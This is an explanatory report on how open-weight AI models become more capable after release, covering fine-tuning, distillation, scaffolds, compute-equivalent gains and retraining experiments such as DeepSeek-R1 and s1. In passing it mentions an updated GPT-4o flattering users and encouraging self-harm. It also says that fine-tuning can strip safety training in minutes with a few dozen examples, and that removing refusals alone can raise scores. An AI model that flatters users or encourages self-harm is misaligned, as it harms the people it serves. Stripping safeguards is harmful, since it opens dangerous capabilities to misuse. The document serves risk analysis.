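# How open-weight AI models become more capable after release

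## What can change after a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing the parameters lets outsiders inspect the model, lets a hospital use it without sending patient data elsewhere, and lets researchers with little money build on work they could never have paid for. The developer's test results describe the model at one time and in one set-up. Afterwards, other people can train it further, connect it to tools or let it work longer on each problem, and any of these may make it more capable.

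### What the developer hands over

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides training into two main stages. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces an unrefined base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for use, partly by supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) and partly by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone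 who downloads published weights gets the trained model for free.

Most developers of open-weight models do not release the training data and code. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents, says that outsiders therefore cannot try a different mix of pretraining data, a different training objective or another architecture. Anyone who wants to improve a published model has to work from the network that was released. In this report, that network is the starting model, and a model made by changing its weights is a derivative model.

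A company that keeps a model's weights private can reverse or withdraw a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No developer could switch off copies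 of a model that other people had already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, still expects that taking down the download page would slow a model's spread.

The developer also cannot hold the model to one configuration. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit requests, close accounts and update the safeguards. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it loses these controls over every downloaded copy. The new holder can fine-tune the copy, combine it with other models, compress it to run on cheaper hardware or build it into an agent that acts on its own. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a news article for the business outlet Yicai, that the Chinese developer DeepSeek adopted a policy in December 2026 that addresses this loss of control. Every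 model the company plans to offer for download must be tested without the guardrails that run on its servers, because the downloaded weights do not include them.

### Four routes to a better result

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger pretraining runs. Post-training and extra computation are the parts of the process that an outsider with the weights can repeat.

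One way to make a released model more capable is to change its weights. Fine-tuning can use examples or rewards, as the developer's own post-training did. Distillation, a cheap form of fine-tuning, trains the model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

Developers can also make a model more capable without changing its weights by building a better scaffold, or harness, which is the program that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. A model may fail a programming task if it has to write its answer in one go, but pass if it can run its code and read the error message.

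Users can also use more inference-time compute (computation while the model is running) by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by having it try many times and keeping the best attempt. Finding better prompts and settings requires the fewest resources. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives standard examples of prompting, such as showing the model a few solved problems, supplying useful documents, or telling it to think step by step. Settings include the maximum length of an answer, and a limit that cuts the model off mid-solution can lower its score even when it is able to solve the problem.

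The ways of improving a released model overlap. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, an early review of such techniques, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) give the example of fine-tuning a system to use a web browser, which changes its weights so that it benefits more from the tools. They also found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

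Published figures on the cost of fine-tuning are hard to reconcile. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps, enough to weaken some of the more robust safeguards, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on reasoning produced by another DeepSeek model, R1, excluding the cost of building R1. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the largest open-weight models need substantial compute and expertise even to run, let alone retrain. Much of the disagreement is probably due to differences in model size.

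Tse and colleagues, who work at the Beijing developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, sort the people who might modify a model into four tiers. Ordinary users run existing programs and copy prompts that others have published. Skilled developers have a single server and can fine-tune with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Professional teams can retrain all the weights and engineer agents. Actors in the top tier have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

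Gains made in one of these tiers can spread to the others. When a professional team publishes its derivative model, ordinary users can download it and get the same benefit. Scaffolds and prompts can also be developed by one person and shared with everyone. Inference-time compute is different, because each user has to pay for it again with each answer. A gain that depends on a thousand attempts per task is available only to people who can pay for them.

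### What a higher score can mean

A derivative of a published model may score higher on a capability test only because it has stopped refusing to answer. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and most tests count a refusal as a failure. If the original model refused half the questions and the derivative attempts them all, the score could rise from 20% to 35% without anyone having added knowledge. Tse and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and cite evidence that the gap widens as models grow. According to the UK AI Security Institute, current methods that use fine-tuning to suppress harmful capabilities can be undone in a few minutes with a few dozen training examples.

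If refusals do not explain the rise, the derivative either makes better use of an ability that was there before or has gained one that was not. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to draw the line between the two. Elicitation, in general, is work done to bring out the performance that a model's weights can support. In their analysis, reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point changes the probability of each answer *y* in a simple way:

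new probability of *y* ∝ old probability of *y* × exp(reward of *y* / β)

The parameter β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. An answer that starts out 1,000 times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by more than about 6.9β, because the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. Training has only multiplied the answer's existing probability, although the result can look like a sudden new ability. An answer with a probability of zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

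Language models give almost no sequence of words a probability of exactly zero, so Li and Liu use the idea of accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Elicitation makes behaviours inside that set more likely, while creation extends the set, for instance with tools, search or new information. The boundary between the two therefore depends on the budget. A solution that turns up once in ten thousand attempts is within reach of a company but not a hobbyist. It may not appear on a single try yet show up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Li and Liu accept this dependence, and offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no unique way of estimating it.

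Post-training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has, according to the Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. The essay compares the base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team receives at the start of the season, and says the best teams gain more from a year of adjustments than from the next chassis. Its best evidence is that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can improve a model more than supervised training on millions. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), made a stronger claim, that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them, so a little more training can revive an ability that seemed to have gone.

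Some evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training is a thin wrapper. One mathematics dataset discussed in the essay kept improving models up to 14.3 million training examples, though most of the gain came early, according to the essay. The essay also acknowledges that post-training can teach new skills. A model can also gain an ability from outside its weights. When O'Brien and colleagues kept biological-threat material out of a model's pretraining data, the model resisted later attempts to teach it the subject far better than models with safeguards added after training, but it could still answer questions when given the relevant text. A scaffold with a search tool could supply such text without changing the weights.

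Training after release can elicit an ability that a model already has or teach it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with very little data and compute, while teaching a new one takes more and is easier to predict. The model's scores before training can be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, they propose measuring how much information training puts into the weights. For each training example, they take the model's prediction loss in bits when it first sees the example, subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences. If the losses on three training examples are 4, 2 and 1 bits, and the finished model averages 1 bit on new examples, the total is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 bits. A large improvement with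 a small total would suggest that the ability was already there. The argument rests on proofs and toy models, so it doesn't give regulators a ready-made test, but it explains why a score of zero at release is weak evidence that an ability is missing.

### As-released and effective capability

These changes call for two definitions of a model's capability. As-released capability is what the published weights achieve on the day of release under the developer's stated test conditions. Effective capability is the best performance anyone could get from the same weights at a given date and budget, including gains from further training, tools, scaffolds and computation.

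An open-weight model's effective capability depends on the date because the resources available to its users improve while the weights file stays the same. Newer, stronger models can be used as teachers for distillation, programmers write better scaffolds, chips get cheaper, and other people publish derivatives of the model. For a fixed budget, effective capability should not fall over time, since users who dislike the new methods can keep the original file and the old tools.

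The budget matters even more, because without a limit, someone with a leading laboratory's money could train the weights into much the same model that the laboratory would have built anyway, and the starting model would contribute little to the result. A statement about effective capability therefore has to specify how much the modifier may spend on one-time preparation and on each task.

Nobody can directly measure the most that a released model could be made to do, because nobody can test everything people might try. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning took a model well past its advertised capability, and they consider such "capability overhangs" poorly understood. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own models before release, and describe the results as tighter upper bounds on what others could extract. That description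 seems too strong, because an attack shows only what one team managed with one set of methods. A better team, or the same team a year later, may manage more.

### One gain, several numbers

The same result can be described in very different ways. If a model's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 20% to 35%, that is a gain of 15 percentage points, a relative gain of 75% (15/20), and an 18.75% reduction in failures (15/80).

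| Score before and after | Percentage points | Relative gain | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 35% | 15 | 75% | 18.75% |
| 80% to 95% | 15 | 18.75% | 75% |
| 2% to 3.5% | 1.5 | 75% | about 1.5% |
| 35 to 48 (OLMoE Instruct) | 13 | about 37% | 20% |

The second row has the same gain in points as the first, but the relative gain and the share of failures removed are swapped. The third row shows how a relative figure can make a very small change sound large. The last row is a real case from Interconnects. It gives the average score of the open model OLMoE Instruct across a set of evaluations, before and after its makers improved the post-training. The final column treats that average as a percentage. The makers left most of the pretraining unchanged, but perhaps not all of it, so an outsider with only the weights might have achieved a smaller gain.

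No single way of reporting an improvement suits every purpose. Gains in points are the easiest to check, relative gains suit tasks where the model rarely succeeds, and the share of failures removed is more informative near the top of a scale, where few points remain to be gained. Some researchers prefer the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Readers always need the starting score and the conditions of both tests, because if the second test was done more carefully than the first, part of the difference can come from the testing rather than the model.

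A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can measure what the model can do now, but not what it will be able to do later. The developer may allow for later gains by leaving a safety margin between the measured capability and a danger threshold, but it needs some basis for choosing the size of that margin. If the weights score 20% on release day, the developer has to estimate how the same weights will score a year later, when used by people with better tools and a budget it never tested.

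## Comparing improvements by the training compute they replace

A developer choosing a safety margin has to compare very different improvements on one scale. Ten points on a school mathematics test may be much harder to gain than ten points on a general-knowledge quiz, and some benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with an agreed way of scoring) do not use percentages. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first broad attempt to convert such results into a common unit, the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They reanalysed other people's published results, which let them cover many techniques without the expense of running their own experiments but limited them to what those people had chosen to measure.

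### From a score to a multiple of compute

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and in a fairly regular way. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p*, and the same model with some enhancement scores *p\**. The next step is to estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score *p\**. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

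The definition assumes that every model compared is compute-optimal, meaning that no other balance of model size and training data would give the same score with less training compute.

One example in the paper comes from work by Lightman and others on mathematics problems. A model wrote many candidate solutions, and a second model, the verifier, chose which one to submit. The usual verifier was trained only on whether final answers were right, so it also favoured bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Lightman's team instead trained a verifier on people's marks for every step. The model scored 52% with the usual verifier and about 8 points more with the new one. A larger model, with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute, scored 72% with the usual verifier.

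So 200 times the compute was worth 20 points. If each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, 8 points correspond to:

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The compute multiple grows exponentially with the gain in points, so small errors in the gain change it substantially. A gain of 6 points would have given a multiple of about 5, and a gain of 10 points about 14. On a test of 500 questions, chance can easily move a score near 50% by two points.

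Most of the estimates in the paper are lower bounds, which don't require fitting a curve. Davidson and colleagues looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it. In one experiment, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so on that test the verifier helped at least as much as that increase in training compute.

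### Five kinds of enhancement

The survey covers fourteen techniques in five categories, including "solution choice" (producing several answers and selecting one) and "data" (making better examples for fine-tuning).

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
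| Prompting | Chain of thought, which shows the model worked examples of step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions and reflects on its failures | over 10 on a coding benchmark | none | about 80 times |
| Solution choice | A verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times |
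| Data | Orca, a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |

In a summary published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Davidson and colleagues estimate that a technique typically improves performance on relevant benchmarks as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would, though the summary's subtitle gives 5 to 20. The one-time cost of every technique was below 10% of the cost of pretraining, and often below 0.1%. Most techniques left the cost per answer unchanged, while others raised it by up to about 100 times according to the summary, though the paper's table lists 200 times for the verifier.

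These figures include only compute. Lightman's verifier needed about 0.001% of the pretraining compute, but people also had to label 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take about 1,100 hours at five seconds each. Orca's method needs a stronger model as a teacher, so it cannot improve the best model, but it can improve an open-weight model that is behind the best closed ones.

### How far to trust the multiples

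The range of 5 to 30 applies to "relevant" benchmarks, and the gain depends heavily on which benchmark is used. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though it could call a translation system. Letting a model look up similar text was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 43 on one text-prediction dataset, but gave almost no benefit on two others. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT on human demonstrations and ratings, which rewarded following instructions. The gain on that skill was equivalent to multiplying training compute by over 3,900, but there was no gain on many standard language tests.

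Researchers also tend to publish the techniques that worked, and to report results on the benchmarks where they worked best. The survey's procedure does little to correct for this. Where a benchmark allowed several comparisons between models, Davidson and colleagues normally kept the one with the highest gain. Keeping the highest is reasonable for a lower bound if a technique gives the same gain at every model size. Otherwise, it selects the size at which the technique helps most.

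A large multiple can also mean that extra compute barely improves performance on the task. In the verifier example, suppose that 200 times the compute had added only 4 points instead of 20. The same 8-point improvement would then equal 200^(8/4), or 40,000 times the compute, even though the verifier was no better. Something similar may have happened with Minerva, a model that Google researchers made by fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers. A straight-line fit gave the fine-tuning a multiple of 5 on an easier mathematics benchmark and 1,700 on a harder one. With a majority vote over many answers, the second figure rose to 1.2 million. The paper calls some of these estimates implausibly high.

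Some of the curves are fitted to very few models. The multiple of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, comes from a line through just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much compute either took to train.

The estimate for chain of thought depends heavily on which models are compared. The figure of 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. That made extra compute look less useful than it was, and chain of thought look more useful. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with Anthropic models that were probably better trained, and got multiples between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the estimate was meaningless.

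The new tests were also less mathematical, which probably explains part of the drop. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* analyzed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. It found large benefits from chain of thought mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models did almost as well by answering directly, unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign.

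Many agents have no meaningful multiple. A language model without tools cannot browse the web or run a program, however much compute went into training it, so there is no *C′*. This is a serious gap in the measure, since some of the most worrying uses of a released model depend on its ability to act.

### When several enhancements are combined

Someone with a model's weights can use several techniques at once, but multiplying their gains together would soon give absurdly large numbers. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns but had too little data to measure them. In one of their examples, the makers of AlphaCode, a programming model, added six techniques one after another to a version with a billion parameters. Its solve rate started at 6.7% and went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the additions left the score slightly lower, and most of the improvement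 came from two others. Together, the six were worth about as much as a 6-fold increase in training compute.

Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to estimate a combined total. They first lowered many of the survey's figures to fit an imagined "average task". Chain of thought, for instance, became about 3, between the original 9 and the later estimates of around 1.5. They then combined the techniques within each of the five categories, using their own guesses about overlap, and arrived at multiples of 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. To combine the categories, they counted the largest multiple in full and raised each of the others to a smaller power:

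total = 169 × 161^*M* × 45^(*M*²) × 44^(*M*³) × 16^(*M*⁴)

*M* is a guess at how well the categories combine. At their preferred value of 0.6, the total is about 45,000, but they considered values from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, which give totals from about 1,200 to 2.4 million. Their estimate of how fast the total had been growing was also uncertain, ranging from 4 to 40 times a year, and they asked readers not to take the central figure of 10 too seriously.

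In one case, two techniques did seem to combine fully. LATS and an older agent method, ReAct, together had a multiple of about 1,800 on HotpotQA, slightly more than the product of their separate multiples. On a straight-line fit, though, this just means that the two methods' score gains added up. Gains can't keep adding up once scores get close to 100%.

### Estimates for reasoning models

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. About a year later, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the 2023 measure to this kind of training. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions,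 the estimate was about 9 times as much. Across a few benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of 10.

Part of that gain came from longer answers. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended thinking mode, and attributed roughly half the gain to training and half to the extra thinking. If the total gain is equivalent to 10 times as much compute, an even split means each part multiplies the effect of compute by about 3. But training also made the model write two to three times as many words as its predecessor even without extended thinking, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects.

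Reasoning training improved results on a wider range of benchmarks than most of the techniques from 2023. Only about 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five points. The biggest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Models barely improved at working out where a photograph was taken.

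Epoch AI acknowledges that these estimates are shaky. It had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the previous model plus reasoning training, and it ignored other advances made over the same period. A bigger problem for a study of open-weight models is that all the estimates are for closed models improved by their own developers. Qwen and DeepSeek had too few usable data points for a curve, and Llama had no clear reasoning version.

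The training also cost more than anything in the 2023 survey. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates the cost for DeepSeek-R1 at about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. Copying the result can be much cheaper. Fine-tuning the same base model on R1's reasoning reportedly cost $10,000, a hundredth as much.

### Starting from a heavily trained model

Most of the models in the 2023 survey had received little training after pretraining. Developers now do much more of this post-training themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. If a developer has already applied an enhancement before release, outsiders can't get the same gain by applying it again.

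Chain-of-thought prompting has lost most of its value for reasoning models, which already reason step by step without being asked. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that asking ordinary models to think step by step still improved their average performance modestly, but made their answers more variable. Reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer with the prompt and gained very little. This finding covers only one prompting technique, so it doesn't show that a new tool or a better agent program will lose its value in the same way.

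More reinforcement learning probably brings diminishing returns, at least on the same kind of task. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess, using 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Over the range they could test, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added about the same number of points, *B*. If that pattern holds, another 10 units of compute would add only about 0.04 × *B* to a model whose developer had already used 100 units, but about 1.04 × *B*, roughly 25 times as much, to a model that had received one unit. An outsider who trains the model for something the developer neglected may be much closer to the second case.

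Better pretraining has the opposite effect. In the chess experiments, *B* was larger for models that had seen more games in pretraining, and a smaller test with a mathematics model showed the same pattern. A strong open-weight model could therefore gain more than a weak one from the same amount of reinforcement learning, if its developer had not already done that training. The compute-equivalent gain also depends on how performance is scored. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The same training would therefore show a large compute-equivalent gain on the first measure and almost none on the second.

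In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) found that gains also differ between starting models in ways that are hard to predict. The study compared eighteen training runs on two small models, using up to 1,532 competition mathematics problems. Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same rarely solved problems, but the correlation between the two models' improvements was only 0.25. Information available before training, such as how often the model already solved a problem, explained less than a third of the predictable variation.

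One fix is to let the multiple vary with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which covers pretraining improvements, replaces the single number with a function of compute, so a technique can have a larger multiple for a large model than for a small one. Doing this for post-training would require results at many model sizes, which the 2023 survey mostly lacked. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the training-compute measure had "serious flaws", especially over long periods, and recommended tracking raw scores in most cases. They also wanted experiments that apply different combinations of techniques to the same base model, since almost nobody had published any.

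## Experiments that retrain published models

The most direct way to measure what retraining adds is to change a published model's weights and run the same tests on both versions. Both versions share the same pretraining, so better pretraining cannot explain the difference in their scores. For example, OLMoE Instruct's average score rose from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. But Interconnects counts many steps as post-training, including extra web text near the end of pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and a single average cannot show which of them helped. More controlled experiments change fewer things at once.

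### How training changes the weights

A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on questions with worked answers. At each position in an answer, the training program computes a loss of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the answer. The loss is 2.3 if that probability was 10%, and 0.7 if it was 50%. The program then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats the process with the next batch of examples.

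Adjusting every weight takes far more memory than running the model. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the memory needed by leaving each large table of weights, *W*, unchanged and training two smaller tables, *B* and *A*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. This adapter can change *W* in only 16 independent directions, so it may learn less from a large dataset than full fine-tuning would. Whoever trains the adapter can share it as a small file or add *BA* to *W* and publish the result as ordinary weights.

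In distillation, the trainer collects questions, has a stronger model (the teacher) write out its reasoning and answers, and then trains a weaker model (the student) on that text with supervised fine-tuning. This requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

Reinforcement learning needs questions and a way to check answers, but no worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. A program gives each one a reward, for instance 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it is wrong, or 1 if a piece of code passes its tests. Then each answer gets an "advantage":

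advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, while limiting how far the model can change in one step. An older method, PPO, needs a second network about as large as the model to estimate future rewards. DeepSeek's method saves memory by not using one.

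When all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the question contributes nothing to training. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one right answer in a group of 16.

### What the experiments gained

DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, and called the result R1-Zero. The run covered 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

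The run took 101,000 GPU-hours, which the *DeepSeek-R1* paper prices at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Several more stages produced the finished R1 model and brought the total to $294,000. This total is well below Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million, but it excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

DeepSeek then used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned six published Qwen and Llama models on them, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made two or three passes through the data and used no reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, the smallest model scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%. The paper's cost figures do not cover this step. Its main comparison includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but omits the six models' scores before fine-tuning.

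In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% on AIME 2024. This model is a close relative of the 32-billion-parameter starting model, with the same pretraining plus its developer's own post-training. They also used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the starting model for their own experiment, which tried to get strong reasoning from as little data as possible. They gathered 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write out reasoning for each, and removed badly formatted ones and any that two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest, they chose 1,000 questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with longer reasoning.

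Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours. At the rental rate DeepSeek assumed, that would cost around $14, not counting the work of choosing the data. The model solved 8 of 30 problems before fine-tuning, 15 after it, and 17 when the researchers also made the model think for longer. With so few problems, the final gain of two could easily be luck, but the gain of seven from training alone is less likely to be.

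Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find the best training data for a much smaller model. Each experiment changed one step of the data preparation, and most used sets of 31,600 examples. They then built a set of 1.2 million examples, about 70% of them mathematics, with answers from QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this set produced OpenThinker3-7B and raised the average score on twelve tests from 24.0 to 55.3.

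| Starting model | Added training | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Reinforcement learning, about 5.3 million answers | 15.6 to 77.9 | 75.8 after |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1 | about 26.7 to 72.6 | about 49.0 to 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning, over 10,000 steps | about 26.7 to 47.0 | about 49.0 to 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 26.7 to 50.0 | 49.0 to 56.6 |
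| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B | 15.0 to 69.0 | 24.6 to 53.7 |

The figures marked "about" are scores for the Instruct version, which is probably a stronger starting point than the pretrained-only model. The two middle rows for Qwen2.5-32B come from DeepSeek's own comparison. Reinforcement learning took much more computation than distillation and gave a smaller gain.

Small datasets seem to work better on large models. Bespoke Labs, a company that publishes reasoning data, released 17,000 examples from R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, compared with the 72.6% that DeepSeek reached with 800,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same 17,000 examples scored 14.3%, no better than the original Qwen model.

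An earlier paper, *LIMA*, proposed that a model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and that a small dataset is enough to teach it a style of answering. Interconnects objected that the benefits of such small datasets showed up mainly on chat tests and did not always carry over to harder tasks. The s1 result does concern hard problems, but it depended heavily on the choice of examples. Training on 1,000 questions picked at random did much worse, while training on all 59,000 gave no substantial further gain.

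Each of these gains comes partly from the retrained weights and partly from the longer answers the model writes after reasoning training, which take more compute to generate. On competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711 tokens.

The same weights can also get very different scores depending on who tests them. DeepSeek reported 49.1% on GPQA Diamond for its distilled 7-billion-parameter model, but Guha and colleagues measured 33.2%. Their own model scored 20.5 points above their measurement, but would lead DeepSeek's reported figure by less than 5 points. Their model scored 24.6% before retraining, close to the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so some of the gain may come from answering in the right format.

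DeepSeek left reinforcement learning on its distilled models to others, although it expected substantial further gains. AceReason and Skywork applied it to the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. In Guha and colleagues' tests, that model averaged 42.9 over the twelve benchmarks, while the AceReason and Skywork versions averaged 52.9 and 51.6, so reinforcement learning added to the gains from distillation in both cases.

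Software engineering is harder to train for than contest programming. A contest problem needs one short program, which a computer can check quickly. To fix a real code base, an agent has to read files, edit them and run the project's tests, and it may earn only one reward for all of that. Slow testing kept DeepSeek from using much reinforcement learning on such tasks in R1. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from open-source projects, R1 solved 49.2%, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base. In contest programming, R1's rating on the Codeforces scale was 2029 and V3's was 1134. DeepSeek expected later versions to narrow the gap between the two kinds of task by running the tests separately from training. Anyone with the published weights and enough computing power could try the same.

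### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000. DeepSeek described these changes as the model developing new reasoning strategies by itself, but concluded in the same paper that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which good questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock.

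*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the two views by giving models many attempts at each problem. An average score hides problems that a model can solve only occasionally. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If reinforcement learning teaches new abilities, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original model when both get hundreds of attempts.

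One study compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, one 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9 percentage points more of a mathematics benchmark than its trained version. In one training run, first-attempt success rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The original models could also solve almost all the problems that the trained models could.

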